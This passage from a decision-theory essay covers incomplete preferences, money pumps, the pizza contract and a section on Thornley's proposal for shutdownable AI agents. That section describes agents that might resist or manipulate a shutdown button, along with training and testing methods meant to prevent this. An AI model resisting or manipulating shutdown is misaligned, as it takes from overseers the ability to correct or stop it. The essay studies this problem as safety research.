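This answers the objection that resoluteness has a downside, but not Gustafsson's further point that having made a plan is no reason to follow it. If the agent in B forgot its plan, its present preferences would give it no reason to avoid A-. But they would give it no reason to prefer A- either. It must choose somehow, and a tie-breaker that prevents losses seems at least as good as a coin toss.

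How much this matters depends on the question. Gustafsson argues against the gaps themselves, so a harmless habit doesn't answer him. Thornley asks whether capable artificial agents would have to give up their gaps to avoid losses, so it is enough for him that an agent can adopt the habit without acting against any preference.

### Offers the agent can only guess at

Wentworth objects that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Someone deciding whether to move to philosophy may think carefully about the future and still not know whether the firm will ask them back. Wentworth suspects that the Caprice Rule looks good mainly because small examples leave out most of the trades that could occur in a realistic environment.

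Thornley answers by assigning probabilities to the offers. Suppose the firm will ask the agent back with probability q, and the agent would then accept with probability r. Moving to philosophy is a lottery that gives A+ with probability qr and B otherwise, and the agent compares that lottery with A. The same method works for longer sequences with more chance events.

An agent can still follow a dominated plan if it predicts r instead of choosing it. Suppose q = 0.9 and the agent expects to toss a coin when the firm calls. Then r = 0.5, and moving scores (3.1, 2.35). The agent has no preference between that and A, which scores (1, 3), so it may stay in A. But the plan to move and certainly return if asked beats A on both functions at this q, as we saw in the previous section. An agent that chooses r considers this plan and so doesn't stay in A.

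The agent's probabilities may also be wrong, or it may overlook an offer. Thornley replies that a missed gain gives the agent no reason to change its preferences if the agent doesn't know about it. This is a fair defence of the preferences, but the agent still misses the gain.

Planning also takes work. An agent that can accept or refuse each of thirty offers has more than a billion combinations of choices, even without chance events. It can find one undominated plan without listing them all by maximizing a weighted average of its utility functions, but it has to choose the weights. Bewley's point that nobody can imagine every opportunity applies to planners too.

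### Must a chance of A+ or B beat A for sure?

If there is only a 50% chance that the firm will ask the agent back, the plan to move and return if asked gives an even chance of A+ or B. The agent has no preference between that gamble and A, so it may stay even if it plans ahead. Some people think it should move.

They argue that moving can't leave the agent with anything worse than A. If the firm calls, the agent gets A+, which it prefers to A. If the firm doesn't call, the agent has B, which it does not disprefer to A. An agent that stays may learn that the firm would have called, and regret the lost raise. This argument relies on the principle that X is better than Y if X's outcome is better in some state of the world and Y's outcome is better in none. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call this principle Strict Statewise Maximality.

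Those who think the agent may stay argue that it does lose something it cares about when it moves to B, because its score on u₂ falls from 3 to 1. The gain on u₁ does not cancel that loss, since the agent would otherwise have preferred B to begin with. The principle requires the move however small the chance of a call. If that chance is one in a hundred, the plan scores (3.98, 1.03), which is almost the same as B. It is hard to see why an agent that may refuse B must accept this plan.

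The principle also produces cycles. Francis and Gustafsson describe three gambles, each settled by the same draw among three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 gives a better result than gamble 2 in state 1, and the agent has no preference between their results in the other two states, so the principle ranks gamble 1 above gamble 2. By the same reasoning, it ranks gamble 2 above gamble 3, and gamble 3 above gamble 1. A small fee would not change any of these comparisons, so a trader could lead even an inert agent round the cycle and charge it for every swap. The three gambles have the same average scores on u₁ and u₂, since each gives the same results with the same probabilities.

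Thornley had raised a similar objection using different lotteries. A defender of the principle replied that his cycle arose only because he matched outcomes to states differently in each comparison. That reply fails against the table, where a single draw settles all three gambles. Another defence is to use the principle only to compare plans, not as a general account of preference. But if three available plans led to these three gambles, each would lose to another, and the agent would have no acceptable plan.

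Ryan Doody has proposed a weaker principle that permits the agent to choose X over Y in such cases but doesn't require the agent to prefer it. This avoids the cycle and also permits the agent to stay in A. Francis and Gustafsson think Doody's reasons would support the stronger principle if they worked at all. In their view, the mistake is to treat a state as neutral whenever the agent has no preference between the two results, because considerations such as pay and fulfilment still favour one result or the other, even if they don't determine a preference.

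They defend a different principle, stochastic dominance, which depends only on the probabilities of outcomes. X is better than Y if, for every outcome either could give, X is at least as likely as Y to give something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome X is more likely than Y to do so. This implies one should take the bonuses in Hare's puzzle, even though the bonus lottery may give law where the other gives philosophy.

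Their argument for that verdict starts with an outcome U, say unemployment with no income, that is worse than both careers in every respect. If a coin decides between A and U, it shouldn't matter which of them goes with heads. The same holds for B and U. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | U |
| Gamble 2 | U | B | A |
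| Gamble 3 | B | U | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | U |

Each row differs from the one above only by swapping U with one of the careers. If the agent can ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome, it must be indifferent between each row and the next and, by transitivity, between gamble 1 and gamble 4. Those two gambles both give U in state 3, so the agent must also be indifferent to swapping A and B between the other states. It can therefore rearrange the careers in Hare's puzzle so that each one is in the same state as its improved version, which makes the lottery with the bonuses better in every state.

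Stochastic dominance doesn't require the move to philosophy, though. Staying in A is certain to give something at least as good as A, but the move has only a one-half chance of doing so. Someone can accept that the agent must take the bonuses in Hare's puzzle and still allow it to stay at the firm. On the scores in our example, the agent is required to move only if the firm is more than two-thirds likely to call. That seems the better answer, although it means that a planner may sometimes learn it could have had the raise.

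### Does planning narrow the agent's choices?

A planner that has settled on a plan becomes predictable. Over enough choices, it might come to act like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it does not happen when the agent knows what it may face. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can tell which it will reach, but it picked its direction arbitrarily. Similarly, a planner at the law firm may end with A+ or B, and nothing along the way makes either compulsory.

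Wentworth replies that this moves the narrowing to the start instead of preventing it. He cares about how the agent behaves after it has picked a plan, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen responds that the other plans were equally permissible, so an agent that picks B from A, A+ and B today may pick A+ from the same options tomorrow. Both points seem correct. The agent's preferences haven't changed, but the gaps in them no longer affect what it does while it carries out the plan. Even the first step can look like a preference, since a planner that foresees both of the firm's offers always leaves A for B.

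The dispute matters in practice for Thornley's proposal to build artificial agents with preference gaps between being shut down and staying on, so that they won't give anything up to influence which happens. Wentworth worries that such an agent could adopt a plan that involves manipulating the shutdown button and stick to it. Petersen agrees that gaps alone would not prevent this, but points out that Thornley's proposal places further requirements on the agent.

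Unforeseen offers are a harder case. Suppose the agent turned down A+ for B and then unexpectedly gets a chance to swap B for A. It has no preference between B and A, but it must keep B to avoid ending with something worse than A+. Its past choice has settled a choice that its preferences left open. Petersen proves that this can't happen if the new choices lead only to results that were available before. If they lead to new results, past choices can settle some of the open choices but not all of them. When all the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two from different classes, the choice among the best options of the different classes always stays open.

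In our example, law and philosophy would be the two classes, with A+ and B as the best options. But we can sort options this way only if comparability is transitive, and large raises break that condition. Law with three raises is comparable to both A and B, yet the agent can't compare A with B. Most incomparable options become comparable when one of them improves enough, so the limit applies to fewer agents than it might seem.

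### Does a planner still need inertia?

Unlike the inert agent, a planner will accept a swap it doesn't want for its own sake if the swap leads to something better. It may also give up what it has for an incomparable option. It can avoid money pumps without inertia by discarding dominated plans and keeping to the plan it chooses.

Inertia can still help the planner choose among the remaining plans. A planner with inertia leaves its original plan only for one that it strictly prefers. At the law firm it moves and returns, because A+ is better than A and B is not better than A. In the two-swap pump it stays in A. It buys both drug tickets, whereas a planner without inertia might buy only the "pass" ticket. Buying only that ticket is also an undominated plan, but it has an expected loss under the lowest prior.

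With finitely many plans and transitive preferences, this combination always permits at least one plan. If the agent's original plan is undominated, the agent can keep it. Otherwise, it can switch to any undominated plan that is better than the original. This is close to Bewley's surprise version of the rule, which also takes a whole plan as the status quo.

The combination still relies on the agent's forecasts. If it moves because it thinks the firm is 90% likely to call, and the true chance is 10%, it will probably be left in philosophy, with a score of 1 on u₂ instead of 3. An inert agent that judged each offer separately would have stayed in A, whatever it thought the firm would do.

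## Would the agent do better by completing its preferences?

An agent that plans ahead can get the law firm's raise while keeping its preferences incomplete. John Wentworth once modelled agents with incomplete preferences as committees with vetoes, and claimed that nothing need be wrong with an agent that won't trade in either direction. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell withdraw that claim and argue that such an agent can do better, even by its original preferences, if it commits itself to more complete ones.

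### The pizza contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell give an example in which they have to share a pizza. They start with cheese, which both like least.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

They receive three offers, each to swap their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

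Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto on trading mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on trading anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Together, the concessions should turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni pizzas, which both men prefer. But if David concedes much more often than John, he loses a lot of anchovy and gets little in return.

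Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. When the two men sign, a random draw decides which of the concessions will bind them. They set the probabilities so that the chance of ending up with anchovy is the same as without a contract.

Suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni or sausage. This gives 64 equally likely lists of three offers. Without a contract, the pair ends up with mushroom only if the first offer is mushroom and each of the other two is mushroom or anchovy, which happens in 4 of the 64 lists. The table shows how many lists lead to each topping, with an average in the last row.

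| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
| John's concession only | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
| Both concessions | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| John's always, David's with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 |

John's concession alone raises anchovy from 9 chances in 64 to 13, and adding David's lowers it to 7. If David's concession applies with probability 2/3, it takes away 4 chances on average instead of 6, which brings anchovy back to 9. The only net change is that 3 chances in 64 move from mushroom to pepperoni. Each man scores pepperoni one point above mushroom, so each gains 3/64 of a point on average.

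With these utilities, both men would also gain if both concessions always applied. But if David valued anchovy at more than 3.5, he would lose, even with the same ranking of the toppings. The randomized contract benefits anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom, whatever he thinks of anchovy.

The contract never helps both men on any particular list of offers. Whenever it changes the result, it replaces another topping with anchovy or anchovy with another topping, and the men disagree about whether that is an improvement. The gain is only in the probabilities, whereas at the law firm a single sequence of swaps led to something the agent preferred. The case for the contract therefore rests on stochastic dominance. For every topping, the randomized contract gives at least as high a chance as before of something at least as good, and for pepperoni the chance rises from 51/64 to 54/64. If both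 concessions always applied, the contract would fail this test, because the chance of something at least as good as anchovy would drop.

### Strong incompleteness

An agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if it prefers some Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. In the pizza example, X is mushroom, Y is pepperoni and Z is anchovy. In the careers example, X is A, Y is A+ and Z is B. Any preferential gap produces this pattern, provided the agent could also get the slightly better or worse version of the option.

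The contract argument works the same way for any such trio. The agent adds a preference for Z over X with one probability and a preference for Y over Z with another. Raising the first probability makes Z more common, and raising the second makes it less common. The agent starts with both at 1. If Z is then rarer than it was originally, the agent lowers the second probability, and if Z is more common, it lowers the first. Z's frequency changes continuously, so some setting restores the original frequency exactly. Overall, this moves some probability from X to Y.

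Wentworth and Lorell also show that preferences without strong incompleteness already fit one utility function. Suppose the agent has no preference between x and y, and none between y and z. Then it has no preference between x and z either, because preferring one to the other would make its preferences strongly incomplete. We can therefore sort all the options into groups with no preferences inside any group. If the agent prefers an option in one group to an option in another, it prefers every member of the first group to every member of the second. So we can put the groups in order, number them, and use each option's group number as its utility.

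The last steps need transitivity, which always holds when each utility function has a veto. The agent from earlier violates transitivity because it prefers z to y and y to x but has no preference between z and x. Its preferences are not strongly incomplete, yet no utility function can give z and x the same value and put y between them. The result also covers only the options themselves, so an agent that ranks pizzas by one number may still violate independence when it compares lotteries over pizzas.

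Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. An agent that can commit itself gains by filling the gaps in its preferences, and can keep gaining until they fit a single utility function.

### What the contract assumes

John and David think about all the offers to come when they sign the contract, but while trading they consider only the pizza they have and the one on offer. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent but think it can be realistic. A designer, evolution or a training process might choose the preferences in advance for an agent that does not look ahead.

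They also consider members who look ahead and value each pizza partly for what they can trade it for. If many vegetarians want to trade sausage for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth having, but its value falls as time runs out. The members would then have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking. But an agent that can compare whole policies doesn't need a contract. It will reject the policy of vetoes because another policy does better on both utility functions. Thornley makes this point about his Caprice Rule.

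He adds that commitments can help a short-sighted agent even if its preferences are complete. Suppose an agent in A can get a raise, A+, only by first taking a pay cut, A-. If it compares one offer at a time, it will refuse A- and miss the raise, even though it can rank all three. It would gain by committing to accept the pay cut. He thinks the pizza example has more to do with the value of commitment for an agent that won't look ahead later on than with gaps in the agent's preferences.

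The contract also requires shared beliefs about the offers. The right probability for David's concession depends on how likely each topping is to be offered. It was 2/3 when all four were equally likely, but it is about 0.48 if each offer is pepperoni with probability 3/8, anchovy with probability 1/8, and each of the other two with probability 1/4. Two people who disagree about the offers may not find probabilities they both like, though Wentworth and Lorell point out that they could also bet with each other or buy insurance. The problem is worse for an agent with a set of priors about the offers, because a contract would have to be an improvement under every prior in the set.

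Finally, someone has to enforce the contract, because once the pair has an anchovy pizza, David would rather keep it than let John have pepperoni. Two people can sign a binding agreement, but readers of the post objected that contracts can be expensive, and that people with private information may fail to agree even when the contract is free. A single agent has to bind its own later choices, and people who think a past plan gives no reason to act will doubt that it can do this.

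Some commitments don't benefit the agent even if it keeps them. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, or if a move to anchovy is irreversible, John gives up mushroom and David never has to give anything up in return. Wentworth accepts that the agent then has no reason either to prefer the completion or to avoid it. He expects such cases to matter less in a world with many kinds of trade.

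### Thornley's two sequences

In Thornley's counterexample, a designer must fix an agent's preferences without knowing which of two equally likely sequences the agent will face. In one, the agent can take A, or take B and then have the chance to swap it for A+. In the other, it can take B, or take A and then have the chance to swap it for B+, which is philosophy with a raise. The agent doesn't look ahead, and it takes A at the first step with probability p.

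Taking A is a mistake in the first sequence, and taking B is a mistake in the second. The chance of a dominated result is therefore

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Committing the agent to A or to B sets p to 1 or 0, but the chance of a dominated result remains 0.5. A randomized commitment does no better, because it makes p an average of 1 and 0.

The calculation assumes that p is the same in both sequences, which is reasonable if the agent starts with nothing. But an inert agent's choice depends on what it holds. Suppose it starts with A in the first sequence and with B in the second. It refuses the first swap in both, so inertia leads to a dominated result every time. The table compares this with three ways of completing the agent's preferences when it still doesn't look ahead. B+ scores (5, 2).

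| Policy | Starts with A, can swap to B, then A+ | Starts with B, can swap to A, then B+ |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | A | B |
| Rank A+ above B, and B above A | A+ | B |
| Rank B+ above A, and A above B | A | B+ |
| Treat A and B as equal, and swap at ties | A+ | B+ |

Ranking A strictly above B, or B strictly above A, halves the chance of a dominated result. Choosing between the two rankings by a fair draw also halves it, and keeps the agent in law half the time and in philosophy half the time, as inertia did. In this version, a randomized contract improves on the agent's original policy, but it can't bring the chance of a dominated result below one half.

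The completion in the last row avoids all dominated results in Thornley's example. Its weights of 0.4 on u₁ and 0.6 on u₂ value A and B at 2.2 each and both improved careers at 3.2. But this completion depends on an exact tie. If changing careers lowers its utility even slightly, an agent that considers one swap at a time stays where it is and misses both raises. Wentworth and Lorell themselves allow for utility maximizers that need a small incentive to trade, and such an agent would also miss both raises.

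If the agent starts with nothing and the first sequence has a probability of 0.6, committing the agent to B lowers the chance of a dominated result to 0.4. Thornley points out that the designer can lower that chance further only by making the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule without completing its preferences.

### Will an agent keep its gaps?

An agent may have no reason to keep its preferences incomplete, even if it gains nothing by completing them. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to protect that preference, because if it came to prefer Y, it would later make choices that it now considers worse. An agent with a gap between law and philosophy has no such reason to protect the gap. If it came to prefer law, it would choose law, which it doesn't now consider worse than philosophy. In his reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley concedes that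 this indifference to completing preferences is an unsolved issue for his own proposal.

The philosopher Tim L. Williamson has argued instead that agents with gaps in their preferences will often prefer to keep them. If an agent turns a gap into a preference, he says, it will later choose between other options in ways that look bad by its current preferences. Thornley found the short version of the argument unconvincing and had not yet read the longer one.

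An agent that fills its gaps haphazardly can end up worse off by its present preferences. Suppose it comes to prefer one job to another even though that means giving up 3 points on u₁ to gain 2 on u₂. In an unrelated pair of jobs, it comes to prefer the one that gives up 3 points on u₂ to gain 2 on u₁. If a coin toss decides which pair it faces, its new preferences leave it, on average, with half a point less on each function than the opposite preferences would. The agent can avoid this without leaving its gaps open if it ranks all its options by one weighted average of u₁ and u₂.

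Completion can be better than inertia, as the pizza contract shows, if the right offers are likely enough and the agent can bind itself. It has no such advantage over choosing an undominated policy and carrying it out. Wentworth replies that in Thornley's examples the agent is only indifferent to completion and never prefers to keep its gaps. That is a fair point, but indifference doesn't lead an agent to change itself, particularly if the change takes effort or can go wrong.

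The prediction that agents *will* complete their preferences is stronger still. A short-sighted agent doesn't notice what it loses through the gaps in its preferences, and a far-sighted one can avoid the loss by planning. Pressure to fill these gaps is most likely to come from a person or a training process that selects agents for their results. A designer who cares only about those results has a reason to remove the gaps from an agent that can't plan.

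### Gaps and the shutdown problem

A designer may also want an agent to have preferential gaps. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposes using them to build agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what would happen without it, and will try to cause the pressing if it has the opposite preference. An exactly indifferent agent would do neither, but a small improvement in either prospect would end its indifference, whereas a preferential gap survives such improvements.

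The proposal is to train agents to have no preference between trajectories (possible courses of events) of different lengths. They keep their preferences between trajectories of the same length, and these make them useful. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that under further conditions such an agent will ignore how likely each length is and do as well as it can given each one. Resisting shutdown usually takes effort or resources, so the agent would achieve less in a trajectory of any given length and gain nothing it values in return.

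These preferences are strongly incomplete by design. The agent prefers a short run with two units of work done to a short run with one, and has no preference between a long run and either. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) therefore applies the contract argument to them, under the heading "Incomplete Preferences Want To Complete". If the agent came to prefer the long run, it would have a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that the agent's designers can anticipate this and should choose to leave its preferences incomplete. He admits that ordinary training may make this difficult.

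His training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so it learns to vary them at random. Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, used it to train simple agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose lengths at random and to collect coins effectively whatever the length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to larger learning agents and to language models. But an agent can choose at random and still be willing to give up one option to get the other, so random choice does not establish inertia. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that the relevant kind of gap is a refusal to make that trade in either direction.

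*ShutdownMod* (2026), on which Thornley also worked, tests whether existing AI agents stop when told to. It inserts a shutdown request into the record of an agent's earlier work and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to halt. An agent could pass this test because it has gaps in its preferences or because it prefers to obey.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the gaps would make an agent perform worse. He describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect an extra coin, but an agent trained to be neutral about the game's length presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax" and doubts that the case for accepting it is strong enough. He argues that an agent that cares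 about people's wishes would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. The neutral agent forgoes the coins by design, because an agent that would prolong the game for extra coins could also resist being switched off for them. Whether the tax is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without the gaps, and Thorstad thinks this hasn't been established.

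Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, put the incompleteness in the human's preferences. A person who has to choose between incomparable answers may choose differently each time, and so look irrational to a machine learning from those choices. For shutdown, they give up continuity and use a lexicographic ordering in which the instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over the task. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of disobeying then outweighs any amount of useful work.

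## Can one utility function account for what the agent does?

A single utility function comes close to describing an agent with incomplete preferences when the agent makes one decision, but it fails when we compare what the inert agent does from different starting points. An agent can therefore avoid money pumps without having complete preferences, and its set of utility functions is not just a roundabout description of a single one.

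### One decision

Each available result corresponds to a point, with its u₁ score on the horizontal axis and its u₂ score on the vertical. If the agent can also choose any lottery over the results, the points form a convex set, which contains the whole segment between any two of its members. If the agent picks a point p and no available point beats p on both functions, then p has the highest weighted average of u₁ and u₂ in the set for some pair of nonnegative weights.

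The points that would beat p on both functions fill the quadrant above and to the right of p. No available point lies there, and both the quadrant and the available set are convex, so the separating hyperplane theorem gives a line with one on each side. This line, called a supporting line, passes through p, because p belongs to the available set and is the corner of the quadrant. It can't slope upwards, because it would cut through the quadrant. It must therefore slope downwards or be level or vertical, so some weighted average of the two functions, with non-negative weights, is constant along it. Every point in the quadrant has a higher average than p, and no available point does. Evren also proves the result for infinite sets of utility functions, following an argument from Fan, Glicksberg and Hoffman (1957).

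Suppose the agent can choose A, A+, B or any lottery over them. With weights of 0.6 on u₁ and 0.4 on u₂, A+ and B both average 2.8 and A averages 1.8. If the agent picks A+, it could be using any weight on u₁ up to 0.6, and if it picks B, any weight of 0.6 or more. If it picks a lottery between A+ and B, the weight must be exactly 0.6.

So after one decision of this kind, an observer can always describe the agent as maximizing a weighted average. But the observer infers the weights from that choice, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the same weights will fit the next one.

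### Levi's rule

The argument depends on the lotteries. Evren describes Klaus, an academic who must book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether she prefers vegetarian food or meat. One restaurant specializes in vegetarian dishes, another in meat, and a third serves both at a lower quality. Let their scores be (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), where the first number applies if the guest prefers vegetarian food and the second if she prefers meat.

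The third restaurant is undominated because it beats each of the others on one score, but no choice of weights ranks it first. If the first score has weight w, the specialists average 4w and 4(1 − w), at least one of which is always 2 or more, while the third restaurant always averages 1. There is no supporting line at (1, 1) because the three points alone don't form a convex set, and the segment between the specialists passes above (1, 1) at (2, 2).

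The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an agent may choose only an option that some utility function in its set ranks best. If the set includes all the weighted averages, this rule lets Klaus book either specialist but not the third restaurant. A rule that permits any undominated option lets him book any of the three. When the available results form a convex set, the two rules permit the same choices, apart from complications over zero weights. In 2012 Yuval Heller proposed a related test, under which an option is acceptable if no lottery over the available options is better. Evren's result implies that, for the preferences he studies, this test permits exactly the options that some utility function in a convex set ranks best.

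Levi's rule doesn't reduce to comparisons between pairs. If the meat restaurant is full, the third restaurant beats the vegetarian one for any w below 0.25. If the vegetarian restaurant is full, the third beats the meat one for any w above 0.75. Klaus may therefore choose the third restaurant when only one of the other two is available, but not when both are. Evren credits Nehring (1997) with first noticing that indecision can produce this pattern.

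The rule also depends on which functions are in the set. Suppose the third restaurant improves to (3, 3). An equal-weight average of the two original functions now ranks it best, but neither original function does, so Klaus may book it only if the set includes the averages. Adding an average can therefore change what the agent may choose, even though it never changes a unanimous preference, as we saw earlier.

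If Klaus has already booked the third restaurant at (1, 1), he stays there under the inertia rule when both specialists become available, since neither improves on both scores. So a single choice by an inert agent can be incompatible with maximizing any weighted average of its utilities.

### Three choices from two starting points

Some utility function still fits Klaus's booking, namely any function that gives the third restaurant the highest value. Ruling out every function takes more than one decision. The inert agent makes these three choices in the careers example:

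1. In A, it accepts A+.
2. In A, it refuses B.
3. In B, it refuses A+.

Suppose a function v gives each career one number, and the agent always ends a choice with the highest number available. The second choice requires v(A) ≥ v(B), and the third requires v(B) ≥ v(A+), so v(A) ≥ v(A+). But the agent accepts the raise because it prefers A+ to A, so v(A+) > v(A), a contradiction.

The last step relies on a strict preference. A function that gives all three careers the same value would fit the choices if the agent broke every tie in the right way. But it would also fit an agent that gave up its raise or swapped careers every week, so it doesn't explain the agent's choices. If we require v to rise with salary, no function fits. The proof doesn't use lotteries or assume that v is a weighted average. If v is a weighted average, no weight on u₁ fits both refusals, since refusing to switch from A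 to B requires a weight of at most 0.4 and refusing to switch from B to A+ requires at least 0.6.

Whether the inert agent accepts a small bribe to switch options depends on which option it already has. Bewley describes an argument that seems to leave no room for gaps in behaviour. Someone who has chosen x over y is offered a small bribe to switch to y. If they accept, they look indifferent, and if they refuse, they look as if they prefer x. The inert agent refuses to leave a career in law for philosophy plus a small bribe, but it also refuses the reverse switch if it starts in philosophy. An observer who ran the test only once would report a preference for whichever career the agent already had.

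*Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler, 2009) argues that sequences of trades can distinguish indifference from incompleteness, but one-shot choices cannot. *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler, 2025) counts two options as indifferent when exactly the same options are better than each and exactly the same are worse. Equivalently, inserting a trade of one for the other never turns a harmless sequence of trades into a harmful one. Law and philosophy fail this test. Swapping B for A- is harmless on its own, but if the agent has just swapped A for B, it completes the two-swap pump and leaves the agent with A- instead of A.

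### Could a cost of trading explain the refusals?

A single utility function v can still account for all three choices if changing jobs is a nuisance. Suppose each move carries a penalty c, so the agent moves only if v rises by more than c. Let v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0.5, v(A+) = 1 and c = 0.7. The move from A to A+ gains 1, so the agent makes it. The moves from A to B and from B to A+ each gain 0.5, so it refuses both.

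The choices fit a single utility function with a cost of trading, c, because the raise is worth more than c but no more than 2c. If the agent refuses to move from law (A) to philosophy (B), then v(B) − v(A) is at most c. If it also refuses to move from B to law with a bonus, then the value of law with the bonus exceeds v(B) by at most c. Adding these shows that the bonus is worth at most 2c. To test the explanation, we can find the smallest raise for which the agent will move within law, which must be worth more than c, and then offer the agent in philosophy a move to law with a bonus worth twice as much. A single utility function with a cost of trading requires the agent to accept either this offer or the earlier move from A to B.

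For example, if a lawyer would move to an otherwise identical firm for another $100 a year, she values the cost of moving at less than $100 a year. Suppose she refuses to leave law for philosophy, but as a philosopher she would also refuse to return to her old legal career with $200 a year added. If the second $100 is worth as much to her as the first, a cost of moving can't explain both refusals. Nor can it explain the inert agent's choices. That agent changes firms for any raise, however small, but as a philosopher it refuses law with two full raises, which scores (3, 5) against philosophy's (4, 1).

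Changing careers might cost more than changing firms because of retraining, so the agent could refuse much larger bonuses to switch in either direction. A better test is to ask a graduate who has neither career and would find both equally easy to enter, because the cost is then the same for both and doesn't affect her choice. If she maximizes one utility function and chooses philosophy over a law job that comes with a raise, she must also choose philosophy over the same law job without the raise. An inert agent that prefers both careers to having no job may choose philosophy in the first case and law in the second.

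The same issue arises with beliefs. The agent that buys the ticket on the drug below 0.3 and sells it above 0.6 trades that ticket exactly as if it had a single probability of 0.45 and a cost of 0.15 per trade. But an agent with that cost would refuse to pay 0.4 for an otherwise identical ticket on a fair coin, while Bewley's agent would buy it at any price below 0.5. The cost could be limited to bets with unknown odds, but it would then be hard to distinguish from a range of probabilities.

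### Utilities that depend on the agent's holdings or history

Another way to keep utility maximization is to let the utility function change with what the agent holds. In law, the agent might rank A+ first, A second and B third. In philosophy, it might rank B first, A+ second and A third. These two rankings fit all three choices without a trading cost.

A separate utility function for each holding can fit any agent whose response depends only on its holding and the offer. For each holding, we can assign 0 to the holding itself, 1 to every offer the agent would accept, and −1 to every offer it would refuse. This works even for the stamp collector who pays to trade in a circle and the agent with a taste for novelty. So the existence of such utilities doesn't show that the agent is safe from money pumps, or anything else about it.

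Utilities that change with the agent's current holding also leave open what it would do from other holdings. A complete record of its behaviour in law determines its utilities in law but not in philosophy. Under the inertia rule, one ordering governs every starting point. If the agent moves from x to y, it won't move back, and if it also moves from y to z, transitivity implies that it would move straight from x to z. Four careers allow twelve possible swaps, each of which the agent may accept or refuse, giving 4,096 patterns of behaviour. Utilities that change with the holding can fit all of them. Only 219 fit an inert agent with transitive preferences, and only 75 of those fit an agent that moves whenever doing so raises one fixed utility function. The inertia rule therefore restricts behaviour less than maximizing a fixed utility function does, but observed behaviour could still easily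 refute it. Bewley similarly says that the testable predictions of his theory come largely from inertia.

Further assumptions can make changing utilities testable too. *Reference-dependent utility with shifting reference points and incomplete preferences* (2007) gives conditions for an additive form of such utilities when the reference point is one of the available options. Suppose, for example, that an agent adds up its gains on u₁ and u₂ and subtracts twice its losses. The moves from A to B and from B to A+ each gain 3 and lose 2, for a total of −1. The move from A to A+ gains 2 and loses nothing. This agent makes the same three choices as the inert agent, but it would leave A for a job that scores (4, 2.5), which the inert agent would refuse.

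Like the inert agent, this agent is safe from money pumps while its tastes stay fixed. Each swap it accepts has gains more than twice the losses and so raises the sum of u₁ and u₂, which means no series of accepted swaps can return the agent to where it started or to something worse. Yet the agent doesn't maximize that sum, because it refuses some swaps that would increase it.

Utilities can also depend on the agent's whole history. If we assign 1 to every history the agent would produce and 0 to all others, the agent maximizes utility by definition. If it falls for the two-swap pump, then moving from A to B to A- has the highest utility, so by this measure it has lost nothing. Its past choices also don't constrain its later ones, because each new choice belongs to a longer history that has never occurred. Some people do care about how they reached an outcome, such as a philosopher who would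 feel disloyal if she left, but we need evidence of that besides the refusal we are trying to explain.

Bewley distinguishes two meanings of rationality: that behaviour serves a person's preferences where they have any, and that preferences generate all behaviour. He thinks the second is very unlikely to be true unless we make it true by definition, and then we must say that people do what they want even under threats of violence. A history-dependent utility function makes the second true by definition.

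In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler raises a similar objection in economics. Behavioural economists usually explain why people keep what they have by letting preferences change with endowments, which treats one person with different endowments as several agents. Mandler objects that economists then cannot test many properties of preferences empirically, or judge whether a person's decisions make them better or worse off. Without that judgement, it is harder to predict when people will change how they decide.

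His alternative is that preferences stay the same but are incomplete. In our example, if the agent goes from A to B to A-, it ends up worse off according to an ordering it had throughout. If it misses the law firm's raise, it could have done better by that same ordering, so we can expect it to reconsider its habit once it notices. If it instead had a new utility function for each career, we would first have to decide which function to judge by.

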